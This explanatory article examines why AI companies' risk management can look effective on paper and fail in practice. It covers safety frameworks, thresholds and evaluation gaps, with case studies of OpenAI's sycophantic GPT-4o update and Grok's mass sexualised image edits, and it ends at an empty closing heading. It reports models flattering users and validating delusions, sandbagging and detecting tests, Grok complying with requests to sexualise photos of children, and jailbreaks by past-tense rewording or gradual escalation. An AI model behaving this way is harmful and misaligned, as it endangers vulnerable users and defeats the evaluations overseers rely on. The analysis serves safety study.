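# Why risk management at AI companies can look effective on paper and fail in practice

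## What risk management at an AI company is, and how it can fail

Risk management means identifying the harm an activity could cause and reducing its likelihood and severity to a level someone has decided to accept. Aviation, nuclear power and banking have practiced it for decades. The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta, started late. The first policy any of them published on severe risks dates from September 2023. They now test models before release, keep lists of risks and employ people to watch for misuse, but some of the harms these practices should have prevented have still happened.

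### The steps, and what an AI company does at each

Risk management follows much the same sequence in every industry. Once an organisation has settled what it is responsible for, it identifies risks, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, compares the estimate with what it considers acceptable, reduces any risk that exceeds that level, and monitors whether the reduction holds. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) draws these five common steps from a review of practice across many industries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses nearly the same list, based on the international standard ISO 31000.

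To identify risks, companies usually start from a taxonomy, a list of risk categories that staff use to decide what to look for. They add threat modelling, in which analysts write out step by step how someone could get from a model's output to real damage, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to see what goes wrong. Campos and colleagues want some of the red-teaming to be done without fixed categories, because a taxonomy contains only risks that somebody has already thought of. In their example, a company may have checked what a model learned about pathogens in training and concluded that it knows too little to be dangerous, but if the model can take in very long documents, a user can paste in the missing literature.

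Companies estimate risk mostly through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, Anthropic ran trials to see how much access to its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies. METR is a research organisation that also tests models.

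AI companies differ most from older industries in how they judge whether an estimated risk is acceptable. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, who cite both figures, report that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is the point at which a model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. This describes the help a model could give, but doesn't cover how many people would try to create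 the threat, how many of them would succeed, or how many others would die. A company can therefore stay under the threshold, or cross it, without having estimated the risk.

Many companies assess marginal risk, meaning how much risk a new model adds relative to a baseline. They choose different baselines, such as the world before such models, their own previous model, or a competitor's. If each company compares its model only with what is already on sale, each can find that its model adds little risk while the total keeps rising. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

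Safeguards are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Companies filter a model's inputs and outputs, ban abusive accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and monitoring should show whether it is as small as the company assumed.

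### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a company publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model fails a test. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the same number. Governments and developers had launched commitments to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twenty companies had signed them by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

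Companies keep revising their frameworks. METR's comparison covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* already lists five later versions, starting with 3.0 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of ratings from a non-profit organisation, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have fuller frameworks than before, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides. In California, a law called SB 53 now requires the largest developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law affects roughly five to eight companies.

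Most frameworks are built on conditional promises. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will apply certain safeguards, withhold the model, or stop developing it. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain safeguards for released models, but only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development. Seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The lack of this commitment in the other five is a serious gap, because a model that testing underrates can cross a threshold without triggering any of the promised responses. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have also set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so the thresholds differ between companies.

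Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what the companies do.

### Three ways to fall short

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, had described that gap before any of these frameworks existed. Some risk management practices, he wrote, "might look good on paper, but do not work in practice". Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, calls a practice ineffective when it misses its objective, for example when a company cannot bring a risk down to an acceptable level. ("Inadequate" has a milder meaning for him: the company could have had the same result with fewer resources.)

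A company can miss in three ways. It may fail to identify a risk. It may identify the risk and misjudge how likely or how severe it is. Or it may be unable to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Schuett then names causes, and leaves the list open:

- reliance on a single measure, such as one taxonomy for a wide range of risks (xAI's framework will show what a list can leave out);
- failure to anticipate that someone will deliberately get around a measure, for instance by stealing an unreleased model;
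- failure to anticipate changes in the risk landscape, such as the systemic risks that arise as more and more products depend on the same few general-purpose models;
- cognitive biases of risk managers, such as the availability bias, the habit of judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind;
- other human errors, such as a person who slips a line while filling in a risk register.

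The causes do not match up neatly with the three ways risk management can fail, which are not identifying a risk, misjudging it, and not reducing it. Relying on a single taxonomy mostly leaves risks unidentified. Availability bias can distort the estimate of a risk, but it can equally keep the risk off the list because no example came to mind. If someone steals a model despite a safeguard, the company has failed to reduce the risk of theft, and it probably also misjudged that risk by overrating the safeguard. Real cases will often have more than one cause, and the evidence will not always show which mattered most.

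Schuett acknowledged that his discussion "remains theoretical" because he had no robust evidence to draw on. He addressed one serious objection, that shortcomings may occur only where little is at stake, since companies assess their most advanced models extensively before release. He answered that this might be true in obvious cases, but he would not want to rely on it. He was arguing for internal audit, a team independent of management that reports to the board, and his argument required only that some shortcomings would otherwise go unnoticed. In 2022, there were few public cases that could show whether such shortcomings occur in high-stakes work.

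He distinguishes ineffective practices from gaps in risk coverage, which are problems with who is responsible for a risk. Nobody may be responsible, two teams may each assume that the other is, or the responsible person may lack the expertise, information or time. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the company used a poor test for such advice, it had an ineffective practice. If the safety and product teams each thought the other was testing, nobody tested at all, and designing a better test would not have helped until someone was responsible for running it. A responsible person who lacks time is a borderline case. The two kinds of failure can look identical from outside the company, because the public sees only the model's dangerous advice.

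### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish two kinds of effectiveness in a safeguard. Design effectiveness is whether it would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether people do carry it out that way, and whether it keeps working over time.

A company might require a second engineer to approve any copying of model weights. If the engineer making the request can choose a subordinate as the approver, the design is weak, and a careful reader of the rule can find that out in an afternoon. If the rule is sound but approvers click "yes" on every request within seconds, someone has to go through months of logs to find the problem, because it doesn't show in the rule itself. Most of Schuett's causes are faults of design or of the analysis behind it, while the slipped line in the register is a fault of operation.

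Campos and colleagues propose a way to tie safeguards to measurements. A company first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then picks a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. It also picks a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a set minimum. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control minimum determine the third. For a given tolerance, a more capable model therefore needs stronger safeguards, and a company that cannot strengthen them has to hold back the capability. A promise of "enhanced safeguards" cannot be used in this calculation unless it specifies how well they must work.

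Outsiders know far less about how AI companies carry out risk management than about how they design it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, external checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks remain limited. Most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audit exists.

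### A small register with invented numbers

A risk register is an organisation's list of its risks, usually with an estimate, an owner and a planned safeguard for each. Ziosi and colleagues propose also recording the assumptions behind the entries, the methods used to produce them and every later change. The register below is for an imaginary company, and all its numbers are made up. "Cases" are those that would occur each year without any safeguard.

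| Risk | Cases a year | Cost per case | Share the safeguard stops | Residual cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud with the model's help | 100 | $0.1m | 80% | $2m |
| Cyberattack with the model's help | 2 | $50m | 99% | $1m |
| Theft of the model weights | 0.02 | $1,000m | 90% | $2m |
| Total | | | | $5m |

The company tolerates $10m of expected harm a year. At $5m it releases the model.

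Suppose first that the company misses a risk. The model also gives harmful medical advice in 16 cases a year, at $0.5m each, and nothing stops it because nobody looked for it. That adds $8m and brings the true total to $13m, which is over the limit.

Suppose instead that the list is complete but the estimated frequency of theft is ten times too low, so the cases occur once every five years rather than once every fifty. The residual cost of theft then rises from $2m to $20m, and the total rises to $23m.

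Now suppose the list and the frequencies are right, but the safeguard against cyberattacks stops 50% of cases rather than 99%. Fifty cases in a hundred get through instead of one, so the row rises from $1m to $50m and the total to $54m. A manager would have worried about this row least because it had the lowest residual cost, but that cost was low only because the company was confident in the safeguard. The same fall to 50% in the fraud filter would have added just $3m. An error about a safeguard does the most damage when the company believes the safeguard is nearly perfect.

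With all three errors at once the total is $80m, sixteen times the written figure. The register shows $5m throughout.

The company could not tell from a single incident whether its written figures were right. Those figures imply that about twenty frauds a year get past the filter, so one fraud in the news would be consistent with them. A stolen model would be stronger evidence of an error. The written figures imply one successful theft every 500 years, and the tenfold error makes that one every 50, so a theft in the first year is about ten times more likely if the company got the frequency wrong. But the theft could still be bad luck, or the company's security could be much weaker than it believed, which would explain the theft as well as a wrong frequency would.

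Real companies seldom write down numbers like these. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that explicitly sets a risk tolerance of the kind they describe, and Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Phrases such as "unlikely" or "sufficiently minimised" then contain the same errors, but nobody can calculate their combined effect.

### The evaluation gap

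Much of the information in such a register would come from evaluations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

One reason risk management can fail is that many tests do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. A model can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Tests can also understate an ability, which is the worse error when the ability is dangerous. In experiments, models have performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

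Even a sound test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable versions. In another study, models that had done well on medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

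Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. A red team that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, particularly when the team had little time or limited access to the model.

### How the cases were chosen

In each of the 2023 to 2026 cases in the following sections, the company had a relevant practice or promise before the event, and enough is public about what happened afterwards to compare the two.

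Published failures are a biased sample, because a filter that turns away a would-be poisoner produces no incident and usually no publication. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how often the same practices worked. Bengio and colleagues note that scarce incident reporting and monitoring make it hard to assess how well current practices reduce risk. Companies may also differ in how much they disclose, so one with many failures on record may be more candid than its rivals rather than more careless.

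Hindsight is the other difficulty, because people who know how something turned out tend to judge it more predictable than it was. An employee's warning looks decisive once the harm has occurred, even though forty similar warnings that month may have come to nothing. What a company knew, wrote and decided before the event is better evidence than what it concedes afterwards. A count of false alarms would make that evidence more useful, but companies seldom publish one.

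## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the harm no test measured

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by Friday everyone had it. Users complained right away that the chatbot was praising them excessively. One asked, mockingly, whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

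Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. Flattery about cereal does little harm, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

That was the company's second explanation, published on 2 May. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days of the release and blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A critical commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called one of the company's early explanations "paper thin". The May post is far more useful, because in it OpenAI described its checks and their results and admitted that it had overruled its own testers. Much of the rest of what is known comes from *What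 OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### How the update passed its checks

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers, reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety or whether users like them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

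Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The standout was a version that staff called HH. These were the checks and their results:

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
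| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm done by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and came back to it more often |
| Expert testers, the "vibe check" | How the model comes across in use | Slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Excessive agreement and flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

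OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a release, but they focused on malicious users and didn't cover the harm of agreeing too readily with a lonely person. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

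According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries remember a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

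OpenAI overruled a vague unease by its own account, but a correct diagnosis by the employees' account. Both accounts could be partly true if people used the word in Slack but left it out of their formal feedback, though no public document settles the question.

OpenAI said it had to choose whether to trust the good evaluations and A/B results or the subjective impressions of some testers. It released the update because users liked it, and a week later said that was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's post, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

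In OpenAI's defence, "slightly off" is a weak warning, and the company hasn't published how many such warnings were false alarms. But the A/B test couldn't show whether this one was a false alarm.

### Why approval went up

A thumbs-up means that a user liked an answer, and people often like being agreed with. A model that flatters its users would also do well in an A/B test, so a good result can't rule out testers' suspicions of flattery. OpenAI weighed users' approval against its testers' doubts, even though it should have expected the same approval if the testers were right.

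OpenAI rewarded the model for users' thumbs-ups in training and then judged the result partly by thumbs-ups, so any bias in what users approve of affected both the training and the evaluation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

A scorecard with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The imaginary company releases a candidate if no measured item gets worse.

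| Item | Current model | Candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding tasks solved | 70% | 73% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 97% | 98% |
| Side-by-side comparisons won | 48% | 52% |
| Users who return the next day | 40% | 41% |
| Agrees with a user's mistaken belief (nobody measures this) | 10% | 30% |

All four measured items improve, so the company releases the candidate. It would have done the same if the last figure had been 90%.

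The candidate's lead in the comparisons may even come entirely from the last row, its greater tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose users state a mistaken belief in 30% of the comparisons. The candidate agrees with them 20 percentage points more often, so in 6% of all comparisons it agrees with the user while the current model corrects them. If users pick the agreeable answer in nine out of ten of those cases and choose at random in the rest, the candidate wins 52.4% of the time (0.06 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.5).

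Besides measuring the last row, the company needs a limit, say 12%, above which it won't release the model however good the other numbers are. Without that limit, a manager could see four improvements and one deterioration and decide that the candidate was better on balance.

Averages over test users also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. In an A/B test with 10,000 people (again an invented number), that would be about seven people. If the update harmed all seven, average approval would hardly change, and some of them might well press thumbs-up.

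### A known behaviour without a veto

OpenAI's account only partly supports treating this case as a risk that nobody identified. The company wrote of a "blind spot" in its evaluations, and said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That change matters somewhat, because how much harm a fault can do depends on how people use the product.

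Sycophancy was a known problem before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and the company acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. In March 2025, a month before the update, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

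OpenAI employees had also argued about emotionally vulnerable users as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was running on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She made this comment after the lawsuits, but employees had debated the issue at the time, in memos and on Slack.

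By April 2025, OpenAI had already identified sycophancy but had neither a test for it nor a rule that would stop a release because of it, probably because the company misjudged how severe the harm could be. It treated sycophancy as a matter of personality, and wrote afterwards that it had reviewed general behaviour less formally than the safety risks it tracked. Of the causes Schuett listed, reliance on a single measure fits best, because the tests that could block a release mostly assumed a malicious user, and OpenAI relied on user approval and testers' instincts to catch other harms.

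The people who approved HH may not have identified one part of the risk, which was that weeks of flattery could help lead someone into a delusion. They could have known that a chatbot flatters people without realizing this, and there is no public evidence that they had made the connection.

### What followed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, let volunteers try some versions early, give spot checks more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The first promise matters most, because with an evaluation that couldn't stop a release, the same people would still have made the April decision by weighing the same numbers.

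The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman himself had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Going back further would have lost OpenAI gains in maths, science and coding. The company described the restored version as more balanced, which it presumably was compared with HH, the version it withdrew. GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, became the default in August.

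That same month the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to the newspaper, ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and gave him practical instructions in its last messages. He had started talking to it about suicide in March, so the case can't rest on the April update alone. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. By October 2026 plaintiffs had filed at least 13 suits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends in *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Digital Trends article cautions that such associations do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI has since retired the model.

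Before these events OpenAI's investigators had searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. In October 2025 the company published its first estimates of such distress. Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) reported that about 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A similar share seemed unusually attached to the chatbot, and 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse, because any product with 800 million users will have many who are in distress.

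OpenAI also built the tests it had lacked, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scores 0.273 on a new mental health test and 0.507 on one for emotional reliance. The October version scores 0.926 and 0.976. The company warns that the tests are new and that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. OpenAI had presented the August model as an improvement on GPT-4o in these areas. That may have been true, but only the new tests showed how much the model could still improve.

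The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done well on a similar measure, people's readiness to come back every day, so the promised veto has to work even when a model does well on such measures.

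### From single prompts to whole conversations

A test with one question can catch some sycophancy, for example by describing a bad business idea and checking whether the model praises it. It is much less likely to catch what happens after days of conversation. After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That autumn, Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

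Anthropic discussed the problem in a paper dated 13 November 2026. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's explanation that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives the paper's example of a user who asks for help finding a recently widowed relative a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the conversation as a whole points to a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. If any answer is inappropriate, the whole conversation counts as a failure.

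A model that scores well on single answers can still fail in many conversations. If it answers appropriately 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a conversation with 20 answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one bad one. At 86%, the chance is 95%. OpenAI reported these two rates for newer and older models, respectively, in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The calculation is only a rough guide because real errors are probably not independent. A model that has already gone along with a delusion may be more likely to keep doing so.

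The paper also criticises counting refusals as a safety test, because it has the same scorecard problem. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect score but leaves the person who asked without help.

Researchers outside the companies have begun to measure the effect of conversation length. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests models with 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. Another model plays the user and applies pressure, and the model under test isn't told what is being measured. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts from episodes in which users suffered psychological harm. They found that longer context substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, and that newer or larger models were not consistently better.

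Other results are more encouraging. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more cautious, 404 Media reports in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) argues that the safer models' results show developers can prevent this failure. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis and found recent models far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Moore and colleagues, because the tests use different models and count different behaviours.

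Transluce also found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model may urge a user to seek support and then write the farewell note the user asked for. This is a problem for automated tests, which often use another model as the judge. Anthropic warns that such a judge may rate an answer safe because it contains a warning, and overlook the harmful material next to it.

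Most tests also bypass the product people use, because researchers usually send their prompts through a developer interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares the two routes in 20-turn conversations, notes that testers almost never use the chat apps. Results can differ greatly between the two. On that Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT behaved by rewriting its system prompt, before it had replaced the model.

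## xAI's framework, Grok's image tool and the reliance on one list of risks

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. When it published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, it listed sycophancy among the behaviours it would test for, and cited OpenAI's post about the GPT-4o update. A company can easily add a risk to its list after a rival's public accident. Around the new year Grok posted millions of sexualised pictures on X, many of them altered photographs of real women and some of children. None of the tests or limits in xAI's framework concerned images.

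### What the framework covered

In August, xAI (2025) sorted severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, two categories that date from its February 2025 draft. Within malicious use, it focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For loss of control, it mainly measured whether a model lies or flatters.

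xAI set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases of MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls these limits "near-meaningless". For the biology and chemistry questions, simple arithmetic supports the charge. A model that answers 4% of them passes, but someone who rephrases a question 20 times then has a 56% chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent.

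Later versions of the document changed as follows:

| Version | Categories | Severity the company focused on | Limits for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 1 in 20 restricted questions, 1 in 2 on MASK |
| December 2025 | The same | California's legal definition: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same |
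| June 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Severe or systemic harm, without a figure | No figures |

The four newer categories come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the June version, xAI (2026) also promised to keep looking for further risks, starting by "compiling a taxonomy of risks". xAI did not mention sexual images in either the December or the June version.

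"Malicious use" seems to include undressing a stranger in an image. The images fell outside the framework because xAI had in mind harms as severe as a hundred deaths from a weapon, which no number of these images would equal. Grok could have met both numerical limits on every day of the episode.

### From the edit button to the first restrictions

On 29 December 2025, X users received a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The new version of xAI's framework is dated 30 December. In it, the company promised to adapt the document before launching major new capabilities but did not define "major".

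On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Requests for images then rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, reports that Grok's account on X posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

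Users could prompt Grok in replies to other people's posts, and they mostly used it that way. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Some teenagers had asked Grok for a harmless edit of their own photo, such as one showing them as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual requests about the same photo, and Grok carried them out.

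X first warned its users. At the start of January, its Safety account threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January (9 January in Newswav's chronology), X limited image creation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it was blocking all users from editing real people into revealing clothing through Grok's account, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

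Conger and colleagues found that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and that after the block Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis. But it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and the separate Grok app and website kept producing sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in one research sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post was gone, anyone with the image's direct address could open it.

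### How many images

That sample came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an organisation that Musk had sued in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. The Center's count is one of three:

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result | Scaled up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | No |
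| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The percentages measure different things. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so Musk's own bikini picture would probably qualify. It did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its figure of three million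 is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, and neither of the other two studies provides one.

The Center found 101 such images of children in its sample and scaled them up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone makes anything from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible, not counting any errors in judging age. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages, then checked by hand the 2% of images that seemed to show someone 18 or younger. Thirty of them showed a girl or young woman in minimal attire. The same rate per image sampled would give about 7,000 across 4.6 million images. The two studies used different definitions and images from mostly different days, so their estimates needn't agree, but both run into the thousands.

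### The rule xAI already had

xAI had thought of this harm. In an acceptable use policy effective from 2 January 2025, xAI forbade users to depict people in a pornographic manner or to sexualise children, and undertook to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The ban concerning children was still in place a year later, when Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) described the images as an apparent violation of it. Demand for such pictures was no secret either. Conger and colleagues mention one forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

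But both prohibitions appeared in a list of things users must not do, next to copyright infringement and spam. They gave xAI grounds to suspend an account. The policy included no test of what Grok would do when a user ignored them, and set no test result that would delay a feature. For biological weapons, by contrast, xAI worked with outside experts to identify the steps an attacker would find hardest, built filters for those topics, and limited how many questions about them a model could answer.

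One general safeguard in the framework should have covered at least some of the images. xAI wrote that it trained and instructed its public models to decline requests showing clear intent to commit a crime with a risk of severe harm to others. A request to sexualise a photograph of a child fits that description, and Grok complied with such requests. Either the safeguard failed or xAI had never extended it to image editing.

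xAI also claimed to monitor public use of Grok on X and to respond rapidly to risks. Bouchaud, an outsider, collected the data from public posts on 2 January and sorted them with an off-the-shelf model. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, reported the highest engagement in X's history without mentioning the sexual images. X introduced its first technical restriction two days later. xAI had tied its monitoring to risks "such as the kind contemplated" in the framework, so its staff may not have been looking for sexual images, or they may have seen them and nobody acted.

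The evidence suggests that xAI knew about the harm and either did not estimate it or decided to accept it. Deliberate acceptance is plausible because Bloomberg Law describes Grok as being positioned as less restrained than its competitors. Reliance on one list of risks, the cause Schuett named, explains why the framework did not restrict the feature, but not why xAI's other policies didn't either. xAI had the technical means to restrict it, since X introduced a fairly effective block two weeks after the surge began.

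### What regulators have done

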